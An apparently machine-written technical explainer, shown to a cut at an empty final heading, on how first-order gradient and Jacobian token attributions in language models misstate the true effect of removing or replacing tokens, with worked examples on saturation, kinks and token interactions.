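# Linearisation error in Jacobian-based explanations: when first-order sensitivity misstates the effect of an input token

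## What a Jacobian score says about a token

A Jacobian-based explanation gives each token (a word or word fragment) in a language model's input a score for its influence on the model's prediction. The score comes from a derivative, the rate at which the output changes when the vector representing the token shifts by a vanishingly small amount. Readers usually want to know what the model would have predicted without the token, or with another in its place, and both of those are large changes. Neural networks are nonlinear, so the response to a large change may not be a scaled-up version of the response to a small one. Linearisation error is the actual change in output minus the change that the derivative predicts.

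### Tokens, logits and gradients

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the steps that follow in a transformer, the standard architecture for such models. Each token enters as a vector, its embedding, which is one row of a learned matrix. Successive layers add to these vectors. After the last layer, the vector at the final position passes through a second learned matrix, the unembedding matrix, which yields one number for every entry in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides by their sum to give probabilities, so the log-probability of token $w$ is

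$$\log p_w = z_w - \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

its own logit $z_w$ minus a term that depends on every logit. An input token can raise a word's logit and still lower its log-probability, if it raises the competing logits more. A score means little until its author states which output it explains.

Write $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$ for the embeddings of the input and $f(x)$ for the single output number under study, such as one logit. A change to token $t$ moves its embedding from $x_t$ to $x_t + \delta$, and the vector $\delta$ is the displacement. The true effect of the change is

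$$\Delta_t(\delta) = f(x_1, \dots, x_t + \delta, \dots, x_T) - f(x_1, \dots, x_T),$$

and finding it takes a fresh run of the network. The gradient $g_t = \nabla_{x_t} f(x)$, the vector of derivatives of $f$ with respect to each coordinate of $x_t$, offers a prediction without that run. The prediction is the first-order estimate, and the linearisation error is whatever it misses:

$$\hat\Delta_t(\delta) = g_t^\top \delta, \qquad E_t(\delta) = \Delta_t(\delta) - \hat\Delta_t(\delta).$$

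The definition of a derivative guarantees only that $E_t(\delta)$ shrinks faster than $\delta$ as $\delta$ approaches zero. It does not limit the error for displacements as large as a whole-word change. The same formulas hold if $x_t$ is an internal activation instead of an input embedding, although the relevant displacements are different.

A network computes its logits from a vector, the final hidden state $y$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to the token's vector $x_t$ is a matrix, the Jacobian $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of $y$ changes with coordinate $j$ of $x_t$. If both vectors have 2,000 coordinates, the matrix has four million entries for each input token. Backpropagation, which computes derivatives by working backwards from an output, gives one row per pass, so the full matrix takes 2,000 passes.

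Nobody needs the full matrix to explain one number. If $f$ depends on the input only through $y$, the chain rule gives

$$g_t^\top = v^\top J_t,$$

where $v$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to $y$. The right-hand side is a vector-Jacobian product, and a single backward pass delivers it for every input token at once. Measuring true effects by zeroing each of $n$ tokens in turn takes $n+1$ forward passes, as Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out. Much of the appeal of Jacobian scores lies in that saving.

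### From gradient to score

The practice began with images. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank a picture's pixels by their influence on a classifier's score for a given class. They started from a linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight seems an obvious measure of its importance. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they took the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score around the picture and used the derivative instead. They interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs the least change to affect the score the most. They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar earlier technique for Bayesian classifiers. Bastings and Filippova trace the use of gradients as explanations in language processing to Li and colleagues (2016).

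A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude. A token has one derivative per embedding coordinate, and these are usually reduced to one number by taking a norm. The **gradient norm** $\|g_t\|$ is most often the Euclidean (L2) norm, but *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. The paper also computes a contrastive score from the gradient of the model's output for the actual next token minus its output for a chosen alternative. A gradient norm measures sensitivity without specifying a particular change to the token. It also cannot be negative, so a token that supports the prediction and a token that opposes it can have the same score.

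**Input times gradient** is the dot product $g_t^\top x_t$. It estimates how far the output would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros, because that replacement is the displacement $\delta = -x_t$, for which the first-order estimate of the change in output is $-g_t^\top x_t$. A negative score predicts a rise. Bastings and Filippova reserve the word "saliency" for scores of this kind and call the plain gradient "sensitivity", since a model may be sensitive at a position where the actual word contributed little.

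*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) makes the same distinction, using the terms "global" and "local" attribution. Its example is a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums put into two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so capital is much more sensitive to the second investment. But if the investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final capital and the second contributes 100. The ranking reverses even though the model is linear. A regression experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) shows the same behaviour in a trained network. For three features with linear effects, the plain gradient was close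 to one throughout, so it did not track the features' contributions to individual predictions.

The third score is the **gradient times a stated displacement**, $g_t^\top \delta$, where $\delta$ is the embedding of a replacement word or filler minus the current embedding. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) explains that a local score must be multiplied by the input, or by its difference from a reference point, to estimate a change in the function's value. This score is the first-order estimate of the change caused by a specific replacement. It predicts both the sign and size of that change, so running the network once with the replacement can show whether the prediction is right.

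*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies this kind of estimate to whole prompts. It expands the log-probability of the next token around the vector for one prompt, estimates the change on moving to a differently worded prompt with the same meaning, and derives an upper bound from norms. It treats the remainder of the expansion as vanishing because the two prompts lie close together in semantic space. However, two prompts with the same meaning can still be far enough apart, relative to the curvature of the network between them, for the remainder to matter. The bound then applies only to the first-order estimate, not to the true effect.

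### Jacobian Scopes

A current example of the gradient-norm family is a set of methods that Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose for attributing a model's predictions to its input tokens. They take $y$ to be the final hidden state after the last normalisation step, so that the logits are $z = Wy$ with $W$ the unembedding matrix, and define

$$\text{Influence}_t = \| v^\top J_t \|_2 .$$

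The analyst chooses $v$ according to what needs explaining, and Liu and colleagues develop three choices.

In *Semantic Scope*, $v$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to a target token. The output $v^\top y$ is then the target's logit, and the score reduces to the gradient norm. In one demonstration on LLaMA-3.2 1B, a small open model, the input word "Columbia" had the highest influence on the prediction "liberal", and "the South" had the highest influence on "conservative". For log-probability, $v$ is instead the target's row minus the average of all rows, weighted by each token's predicted probability. For a contrast between two candidate words, $v$ is the difference of their rows.

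*Fisher Scope* looks at the entire predicted distribution $p$. The Fisher information matrix

$$F = W^\top \left( \mathrm{diag}(p) - p p^\top \right) W$$

describes how strongly a small move of $y$ in any direction alters that distribution, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard gauge of how far one distribution lies from another. Its leading eigenvector $u_1$ is the direction of greatest alteration, and Fisher Scope sets $v = u_1$. How much this single direction captures is an empirical matter. Over 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a test in which predicting the last word requires the whole passage, it accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity in LLaMA-3.2 1B. Further eigenvectors cost one backward pass each.

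*Temperature Scope* explains the model's confidence. The logits equal $\|y\|$ times $W\hat y$, where $\hat y = y/\|y\|$ is the hidden state scaled to length one. For a fixed direction, a longer $y$ scales up all the logits and makes the distribution more sharply peaked, as a lower temperature would. The gradient of $\|y\|$ with respect to $y$ is $\hat y$, so $v = \hat y$. Liu and colleagues recommend Temperature Scope for numerical forecasting, where the predicted distribution over number tokens is roughly a bell curve and $\|y\|$ controls its width.

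All three take little compute. For one example on a single workstation graphics card, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass took 0.027 seconds.

Liu and colleagues justify the norm with a short proof. Let a small perturbation $\delta$ of fixed maximum length $\varepsilon$ act on the embedding $x_t$. To first order it changes $y$ by $J_t \delta$, and the part of that change along $v$ is $v^\top J_t \delta$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, gives

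$$v^\top J_t \delta \;\le\; \| v^\top J_t \|_2 \, \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon \, \| v^\top J_t \|_2 .$$

Both inequalities become equalities when $\delta$ has length $\varepsilon$ and points the same way as the gradient $J_t^\top v$. Hence

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} v^\top J_t \delta = \varepsilon \, \| v^\top J_t \|_2 ,$$

and the influence score is, up to the factor $\varepsilon$, the largest first-order change that any perturbation of that size can cause.

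The proof is correct, but its result is narrow. The maximum is over every direction in embedding space, but the vocabulary has only a finite set of embeddings, and the maximising direction will not in general lead to any of them. The same $\varepsilon$ applies to every token, although removing one token may require a larger displacement than removing another. The choice of norm also determines which perturbations count as equal in size. For example, an L1 score gives the largest first-order change when each coordinate can move independently by at most $\varepsilon$. Finally, the maximum covers only the first-order change, and the largest true effect at any finite $\varepsilon$ may be bigger or smaller.

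This last restriction also applies to Fisher Scope, whose score is second-order in the KL divergence but still first-order in the network. The divergence has no first-order term at the original input, so its expansion starts with the second-order term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\, \delta$. Liu and colleagues show that $J_t^\top F J_t$ is the exact Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of the divergence at $\delta = 0$. The part of the Hessian that contains the network's own curvature vanishes there because it is multiplied by the gradient of the divergence, which is zero at that point. Away from the original input this gradient is generally nonzero, so the network's curvature contributes to the Hessian again.

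### Direction mismatch and linearisation error

A high gradient norm can fail to predict the effect of removing a token because the norm ignores the direction of the displacement, and also because the first-order estimate can itself be wrong. A small example isolates the first reason. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the output's gradient at the token is $g_t = (3, 4)$, so the gradient norm is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. If removal means the displacement $(-4, 3)$, the first-order estimate is $3 \times (-4) + 4 \times 3 = 0$. If it means $(-3, -4)$, the estimate is $-9 - 16 = -25$, the largest magnitude the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows for a displacement of that length. The estimates differ even though both displacements have length 5 and the norm score is 5 in both cases.

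These displacements result from zeroing the embeddings $(4, -3)$ and $(3, 4)$, so they can be used to check another score. Several papers compute "input times gradient" without the dot product. *GlobEnc* (2022) multiplies the embedding and the gradient coordinate by coordinate and takes the L2 norm of the result, and Liu and colleagues use the same formula for their input-times-gradient baseline. The norm discards the signs, so contributions that would cancel in the dot product no longer cancel.

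| Embedding | Displacement on zeroing | Gradient norm | Norm of coordinate-wise product | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −3) | (−4, 3) | 5 | 17.0 | 0 |
| (3, 4) | (−3, −4) | 5 | 18.4 | −25 |

Despite its name, the coordinate-wise version barely separates the two cases.

Suppose the output is linear, $f = 3a + 4b$ for an embedding $(a, b)$. The true effects of removing the two tokens are then 0 and −25, and the first-order estimates match them exactly, so the linearisation error is zero. The norm score is still 5 for both tokens. This is a direction mismatch, because the norm measures sensitivity in the most damaging direction, while removal moves the embedding in a different one. Multiplying the gradient by the actual displacement fixes this and requires no further run of the network.

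Now let the output be $f = \max(3a + 4b,\ 20)$, which is flat wherever $3a + 4b$ is below 20. At the embedding $(3, 4)$ its value is 25 and its gradient is again $(3, 4)$. Zeroing moves the embedding directly against the gradient, the direction in which the output initially falls fastest, and the first-order estimate is −25. The output falls only from 25 to 20, so the true effect is −5 and the linearisation error is 20. Ancona and colleagues give an identity for zeroing a single feature that explains this error when extended to a whole embedding. The true effect equals the displacement times the *average* gradient along the straight path to zero. Here the starting gradient of $(3, 4)$ holds for only the first fifth of the path and the gradient is zero for the rest, so the average is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and its product with $(-3, -4)$ is −5.

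Both failures can affect the same token. Suppose the linear output gains a curved term, $f = 3a + 4b + (a - 4)^2$, and the token's embedding is $(4, -3)$. The extra term has zero slope there, so the gradient remains $(3, 4)$ and the first-order estimate for zeroing remains 0, but the true effect is 16. A gradient norm of 5 would correctly flag the token as influential, but only by coincidence, since the effect comes entirely from curvature that the gradient does not contain.

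Isolating linearisation error therefore requires comparing $\hat\Delta_t(\delta)$ with $\Delta_t(\delta)$ for the same $\delta$. A disagreement between a gradient-norm ranking and the results of actual removals, such as those in the token-zeroing benchmark that Liu and colleagues run, does not by itself measure this error.

Liu and colleagues list "linearized causality" first among the limitations of their method. They describe its attributions as local, holding "in the linear neighborhood of the input", and consider the method closer to other gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path, than to techniques that intervene on the network and observe the effect. This limitation includes linearisation error but not direction mismatch, which would affect a norm score even in a network that was linear everywhere.

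## Token removal as a large step, and what the linear estimate leaves out

The size of the linearisation error depends on how the token is removed. A transformer has no built-in value for an absent word, so something has to replace it, and each replacement moves the embedding by a different amount and in a different direction. Two common kinds of removal do not move the embedding at all, so there is no displacement to multiply by the gradient.

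### Ways to remove a token

Liu and colleagues zero the embedding in their main benchmark, then repeat the benchmark with a padding token, the filler used to make texts equal in length. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines second derivatives with masking to score tokens, and allows a zero vector, a mean embedding or a special learned vector as the mask. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five kinds of removal: zeroing the embedding, inserting the model's mask token, hiding the token from attention, cutting it out of the sequence, and marginalising, which means averaging the predictions over replacement tokens that a language model proposes. All three studies remove input tokens, not internal activations.

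| Removal | What happens to token $t$ | Displacement $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | Its embedding becomes 0 | $-x_t$ |
| Padding or mask token | Its embedding becomes the filler's, $e_{\text{fill}}$ | $e_{\text{fill}} - x_t$ |
| Mean embedding | Its embedding becomes an average, $\bar e$ | $\bar e - x_t$ |
| Substitution | Its embedding becomes that of another word, $e_b$ | $e_b - x_t$ |
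| Marginalisation | Many substitutions, with the outputs averaged | $e_b - x_t$, different for each substitute |
| Attention masking | Other positions stop reading from it | None |
| Deletion | It leaves the sequence and later tokens move up | None |

The choice of filler can change the true effect severalfold. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the tokens that Fisher Scope ranked highest in the LAMBADA passages, the target's log-probability fell by an average of 1.81 for Gemma-3 4B. When they used padding tokens instead, it fell by 0.52. For LLaMA-3.2 1B, padding caused the larger drop, 1.69 compared with 1.32 for zeros. The Jacobian scores were the same in both experiments because their formula doesn't include the filler. The padding positions stayed visible to attention, and the experimenters avoided markers for the beginning or end of a text because these can act as attention sinks, tokens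 that draw a large share of attention regardless of content. In the Qwen models, however, the padding token is also the end-of-text marker.

Marginalisation has a separate displacement for each substitute token. Averaging the first-order estimates over the substitutes gives the gradient times the average displacement. The true effect is an average over separate runs of the network, one for each substitute. Because the network is nonlinear, this generally differs from the effect of inserting the averaged embedding in a single run.

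Attention masking changes the computation inside the network. In an attention layer, position $i$ collects information from the positions it can see by averaging their vectors, with weights

$$a_{it} = \frac{e^{s_{it}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{it}$ is a score for how relevant token $t$ is to position $i$. Masking deletes $e^{s_{it}}$ from the numerator and the denominator, in every layer. The weight on the token becomes exactly zero and the remaining weights grow until they again sum to one. No embedding can reproduce this, since an exponential is positive for every finite score. Even a zero embedding takes a share of the attention. If the layer has no bias terms, its score is 0 and the exponential of that score is 1, so in the first layer the token dilutes the average without adding anything to it.

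A derivative can still estimate the effect of masking if it is taken with respect to the mask. Let a gate $m_t$ multiply $e^{s_{it}}$ wherever it occurs, with $m_t = 1$ when the token is present and $m_t = 0$ when it is masked. The first-order estimate of the effect of masking is then $-\partial f/\partial m_t$. This estimate also has a linearisation error. For a single attention head with fixed scores and weight $a$ on the token, it equals $1-a$ times the true change in the head's output.

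Hase and colleagues' Taylor Search uses a gradient of this kind to look for a small set of tokens that preserves the prediction. The gradient, taken with respect to the keep-or-drop vector, determines which token to swap in and which to swap out. On all five datasets in their main results, the sets it found preserved the model's confidence less well than the best of a random sample of sets, at a similar number of passes through the network. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question task, confidence fell by 6.0 points with Taylor Search and rose by 0.6 points with random search. The comparison is between whole search procedures, and random search also tries far more varied sets, so the gradient's inaccuracy may explain only part of the gap.

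### Substitution and deletion in HotFlip

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the first-order estimate to find small edits that make a text classifier err. They represent each character by a one-hot vector $o$, which has a 1 at that character's place in the alphabet and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ is then a displacement with $-1$ in place $a$ and $+1$ in place $b$, and the estimated change in the classifier's loss $L$ is

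$$\hat\Delta_{a \to b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial o^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial o^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every character at every position. Finding the exact changes would take a separate run for each possible edit.

The same formula works for whole tokens. A token's embedding is its one-hot vector times the embedding matrix, so by the chain rule the derivative for word $b$ is $g_t^\top e_b$. The estimated effect of replacing word $a$ with word $b$ is then $g_t^\top (e_b - e_a)$, the gradient times the displacement between their embeddings. Multiplying the embedding matrix by $g_t$ ranks every word in the vocabulary as a replacement.

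In one-hot space every substitution has the same length, $\sqrt 2$, but the resulting changes in the network's internal representation can differ greatly in size. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that altering one character often moved a word's representation in their character-level classifier far from the original. In one of their chosen examples, after "past" became "pas!t", the nearest words were "pasturing", "pasture", "pastor" and "Task".

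To make several edits, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and adds up the estimates, so each linear estimate covers only one edit. With beam search, which keeps several promising sequences of edits at each stage, it fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when an attack counted only if the classifier gave the wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9. This result shows that the gradient ranks edits well enough for an attacker, who needs only one damaging combination, but it gives little evidence about whether the estimate for any particular edit is the right size.

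HotFlip also handles deletion, which it represents as a sequence of substitutions. Deleting a character from a word shifts every later character one place to the left, and each affected position adds its own difference of derivatives to the estimate. If $N$ positions change, the displacement has length $\sqrt{2N}$ in one-hot space, and Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the estimate by that length to compare it with single substitutions. The scheme depends on a fixed number of character slots per word, with at least one padding slot at the end.

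Under the same description, deleting the tenth word of a 500-token prompt to a language model would change about 490 positions, and the last position, whose output gives the model's prediction, would need a filler. Deletion in a transformer is more naturally described as masking the token and then moving all later tokens one position closer to the start. The gradient $g_t$ describes neither the masking nor the shift, because it holds the sequence length, the positions and the set of tokens visible to attention fixed while one vector changes.

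### The out-of-distribution objection

A network that was not trained on zero vectors or mask tokens may respond arbitrarily to these out-of-distribution inputs. Hooker and colleagues objected that, after such an ablation, nobody can tell whether performance fell because information was removed or because the input was unfamiliar to the model. Hase and colleagues think this objection is too weak as it stands, because for one trained model and one input, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change.

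Their own objection is that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the prediction on an out-of-distribution input may depend heavily on the random starting weights and training settings, because no data constrained it. Their example is a classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Explaining one of its predictions by masking the word means comparing that prediction with the output for the mask token alone. The training data contained no such input, so this output depends largely on the starting weights and training settings, yet it enters every score.

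To test how much the removal method matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks. They removed the same random tokens in five ways and compared the resulting accuracy. Attention masking and the mask token reduced accuracy least. For BERT on a sentiment task, zeroing the embedding lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the mask token did. Marginalisation was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. This suggests that accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange an input is, because a plausible replacement word can make an input look normal and still supply false evidence.

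Their remedy is to add ablated copies of the training texts, with the correct labels, to every training batch. Accuracy on ablated inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between kinds of removal nearly disappeared, while accuracy on ordinary test data fell by an average of 0.7 points. Because the remedy requires retraining the classifier, it does not help someone who wants to explain an existing language model as it is.

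If zeroing a token sends the network into a region where its output is arbitrary, a large gap between the linear estimate and the actual effect may reflect the unusual endpoint more than any fault in the gradient as a description of ordinary inputs. This is a reason to choose a more natural replacement and test the estimate against the effect of that change. The estimate may still be inaccurate, because a familiar replacement word can also be far from the original.

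### The exact error

Once the displacement is fixed, calculus gives the error exactly. Move the embedding along the straight path from $x_t$ to $x_t + \delta$, keep the other tokens where they are, and let $\varphi(u)$ be the output after a fraction $u$ of the journey:

$$\varphi(u) = f(x_1, \dots, x_t + u\delta, \dots, x_T), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

The slope at the start is the first-order estimate, $\varphi'(0) = g_t^\top \delta$. The true effect is the integral of the slope over the whole path. Subtracting one from the other gives

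$$E_t(\delta) = \int_0^1 \big(\varphi'(u) - \varphi'(0)\big)\, du.$$

The slope at $u$ differs from the initial slope by all the curvature accumulated so far, which is the integral of $\varphi''$ from 0 to $u$. Curvature at a given point therefore affects the slope over the rest of the path, a length of $1-u$. Write $H(u)$ for the Hessian of $f$ with respect to $x_t$ at the point reached after a fraction $u$. Since $\varphi''(u) = \delta^\top H(u)\, \delta$,

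$$E_t(\delta) = \int_0^1 (1-u)\, \delta^\top H(u)\, \delta \; du.$$

This is Taylor's theorem with the remainder in integral form. Separating the Hessian at the starting point from its later changes gives

$$E_t(\delta) = \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H(0)\, \delta + \int_0^1 (1-u)\, \delta^\top \big(H(u) - H(0)\big)\, \delta \; du.$$

The factor of one half is the integral of $1-u$. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses this split for internal activations, where $\delta$ is the difference between a component's activations on two matched prompts. The derivation is the same for an input embedding, because it requires only that the output depend smoothly on the vector.

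The half-Hessian term depends on the network only at the original input, so a Hessian-vector product can compute it without an ablation. The remaining integral depends on the network's behaviour along the path. If the Hessian changes at a limited rate, this remainder grows at most with the cube of the displacement's length. Halving the displacement would then cut the half-Hessian term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth, but an experimenter measuring the effect of replacing a whole word cannot shorten the displacement.

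Pramanik and colleagues use a more compact form for input tokens, in which the error is $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$ with the Hessian evaluated at some intermediate point. The formula is exact, but the theorem does not identify the point. They also claim that if every eigenvalue of that Hessian has magnitude at least $\mu$, the error is at least $\tfrac12 \mu \|\delta\|^2$. This can fail when some eigenvalues are positive and others negative. For example, $f = \tfrac12(a^2 - b^2)$ has eigenvalues 1 and −1 everywhere, so the bound implies an error of at least 1 for a displacement of $(1,1)$, but the two curvatures cancel and the error is zero. A remark after their proof mentions sign-cancelling directions, but the stated bound does not exclude them. Strong curvature makes a large linearisation error possible, but the error also depends on the direction of the displacement.

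Pramanik and colleagues take the gradient at the ablated input in their main error formula, whereas a Jacobian score takes it at the original input. The two choices give different estimates of the same effect. With the gradient from the far end of the path, the error is

$$\Delta_t(\delta) - \varphi'(1) = -\int_0^1 u\, \delta^\top H(u)\, \delta \; du.$$

The sign has changed, and the weight $u$ on the curvature is now largest near the ablated input instead of the original one. If the curvature along the path never changes sign, the true effect lies between the two estimates. If the curvature is constant, their average is exact.

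The far-end gradient takes a lot of compute for single-token ablations, because each ablated input needs its own forward and backward pass, and the forward pass alone would already give the true effect. But in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation, one backward pass covers every component. Zhang and Wang describe the method as linearising around the run on a corrupted prompt. Linearising around the clean run would take the same amount of compute, but it would also change the rest of the context, so it would estimate a different intervention.

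### A saturated example

A function of one variable shows how far apart the two ends can be. Let

$$f(s) = 4\,\sigma(s), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ rises steeply near $s = 0$ and flattens towards 1 as $s$ grows. Suppose a token provides strong evidence for a prediction, so that $s = 4$ with the token and $s = 0$ without it. Removing the token lowers the output from 3.928 to 2, but the derivative of $f$ at $s = 4$ is only 0.0707 because the sigmoid is nearly flat there.

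| Change in $s$ | Derivative at the start | First-order estimate | True effect | Linearisation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 0.0707 | −0.283 | −1.928 | −1.645 |
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 4 | 1.928 | −2.072 |

The first-order estimate captures about 15% of the true effect of removing the saturated token. An error this large can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second token's contribution to the output is exactly linear and equal to 0.5, so that its first-order estimate and true effect are both −0.5. Ranking by first-order estimates would place this token above the saturated one, even though removing the saturated token lowers the output almost four times as much.

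An analyst who used the gradient at the ablated input to estimate the removal would get −4, more than twice the true effect of −1.928, because the slope is steep at zero and decreases with distance from zero. The true effect must lie between −0.283 and −4 because the curve bends the same way throughout. The average of the two estimates is −2.141, which is off by 0.213.

The split between the half-Hessian term and the remainder also depends on the starting point. From $s = 4$, the second derivative is −0.0681 and the half-Hessian term is −0.545, about a third of the error. From $s = 0$, the second derivative is exactly zero because the sigmoid switches there from bending upwards to bending downwards. The half-Hessian term is therefore also zero, and the remainder makes up the entire error of −2.072. Zero curvature at the input does not guarantee that the linear estimate will be accurate for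 a large step.

Gradient explanations have long had this problem. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) warns that gradient methods can mislead where the local gradient vanishes. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) singles out recurrent networks, where sigmoid and similar saturating functions are common. In transformers, the softmax that computes attention weights can also saturate.

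### Kinks

The Taylor formula needs second derivatives all along the path, and some networks do not have them. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(z, 0)$, has slope 0 for negative $z$ and slope 1 for positive $z$, so it has no derivative at $z = 0$. A network that combines ReLUs only with linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network is linear within each one. Its Hessian is zero inside the regions and does not exist on the boundaries between them.

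Such a network can still have a large linearisation error, and all of it comes from crossing kinks. Suppose the slope $\varphi'$ jumps by $J_k$ when the path crosses a boundary at fraction $u_k$. The new slope applies to the remaining $1-u_k$ of the path, so

$$E_t(\delta) = \sum_k (1-u_k)\, J_k.$$

An early crossing counts for more than a late one with the same jump, just as early curvature does in a smooth network.

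Pramanik and colleagues give a small example, $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the input $(0,0)$. The argument of the ReLU is −2, so the output and both derivatives are zero. Moving to $(2.1, 0)$ raises the argument to 0.1 and the output to 0.1. The first-order estimate of this change is zero, so the linearisation error is 0.1. In terms of the formula, the path meets the kink after $2/2.1$ of its length, or about 95%. The slope along the path jumps there from 0 to 2.1 and stays at 2.1 for the remaining 5%.

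The example is part of their case for adding second derivatives to token scores, but the Hessian at $(0,0)$ is also zero. Any correction that uses only derivatives at the starting point, whatever their order, misses the effect too. Finding it requires evaluating the network or its gradient beyond the kink.

Current language models mostly use smoother activation functions. Zhang and Wang note that the common GELU and SiLU functions have bounded third derivatives, that softmax is smooth, and that normalisation layers are smooth except near inputs with zero variance. If the model does not add a position vector to the embedding, a zero-vector ablation produces exactly such an input in the first layer.

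Even when a function is smooth, its local Hessian can be a poor guide to its curvature farther away. The function $\tfrac1k \log(1 + e^{kz})$ is a smooth version of the ReLU that bends more sharply as $k$ increases. At $z = -2$, its second derivative is about 0.105 for $k = 1$ but only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ for $k = 10$. In both cases, the slope is close to 1 once $z$ is well above zero. For $k = 10$, the bend near zero is therefore almost undetectable from the second derivative at $z = -2$, although a large increase in $z$ will cross it.

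### Removing several tokens together

When an experimenter removes a set of tokens, the first-order estimate is simply the sum of the individual estimates. The half-Hessian term is more complicated. Let $\delta_i$ be the displacement of token $i$ and let $H_{ij}$ be the block of the full Hessian that describes how the gradient at token $i$ changes when token $j$ moves. The term becomes

$$\tfrac12 \sum_i \delta_i^\top H_{ii}\, \delta_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne j} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j.$$

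The diagonal blocks $H_{ii}$ describe the curvature in each token separately. The off-diagonal blocks describe interactions. For two tokens in a smooth network, there is an exact version:

$$\Delta_{12} - \Delta_1 - \Delta_2 = \int_0^1 \!\! \int_0^1 \delta_1^\top H_{12}(u,v)\, \delta_2 \; du\, dv,$$

where $\Delta_{12}$ is the effect of removing both tokens, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the effects of removing one at a time, and $H_{12}(u,v)$ is the interaction block after moving the first token by a fraction $u$ and the second by a fraction $v$.

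Interactions between tokens can make the sum of their first-order estimates overstate the effect of removing them together. Let $f = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are each 1 when their token is present and 0 when it is absent. With both tokens present, removing either one or both lowers $f$ from 1 to 0. The first-order estimate for each single removal is −1, which is correct, but the sum of −2 overstates the joint effect by 1. The diagonal of the Hessian is zero, so the whole error comes from the off-diagonal entries.

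Redundant tokens produce the opposite failure. Let $f = 4\min(1,\, a+b)$, with $a = b = 1$ when both tokens are present. Removing either token alone leaves the output at 4, while removing both lowers it to 0. The gradient at $a = b = 1$ is zero, so the first-order estimate has no linearisation error for either single removal, even though the two tokens together account for the whole output. A text can easily have this structure, for example when it mentions a name twice and a single mention would be enough to predict the name again.

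Single-token ablation runs the real network, but it misses the pair as completely as the gradient does because it changes only one token at a time. A researcher who checks a gradient score against single-token ablations would find perfect agreement here, and both methods would rate the tokens as unimportant.

The saturated function $4\,\sigma(s)$ has both problems. Suppose two tokens each contribute 4 to $s$, so that $s = 8$ at the original input. Removing one token leaves $s = 4$ and lowers the output by only 0.071, but removing both lowers it by 1.999. For the pair, the first-order estimate of the change is −0.011, and the sum of the two single ablations is −0.141. Using single-token ablations instead of gradients reduces the error slightly, but most of the effect appears only when both tokens are removed.

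Methods that treat tokens or components separately need these interactions to be small, unless they are used only to measure individual effects. Pramanik and colleagues argue that their token scores approximately add up to the effect of masking the entire context, which assumes that the off-diagonal blocks are negligible. For internal activations, Zhang and Wang correct each component for its own curvature and point out that off-diagonal terms do not affect a ranking based on patching one component at a time. They are right, but such a ranking can still put two redundant components at the bottom. They estimate that measuring all the interactions among $n$ components would take on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products.

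Testing sets of tokens directly is harder, because $n$ tokens have $2^n$ subsets. Hase and colleagues could check every subset only for short inputs, typically of ten tokens or fewer. For longer inputs they ran several local searches in parallel, each of which makes small changes to the current set and keeps those that a real ablation shows to be improvements. They compared this with LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many partly masked copies of the input and picks the tokens with the highest weights. On BoolQ, removing the tokens selected by the parallel search lowered the model's confidence by an average of 72.8 points, against 52.0 for LIME. Neither method takes a derivative of the network, so local linearisation error does not contribute to the gap. LIME's limited sample of masked copies may account for some of it. The rest is consistent with interactions between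 tokens, which LIME cannot represent because it adds up a separate weight for each token.

### Changes in the whole distribution

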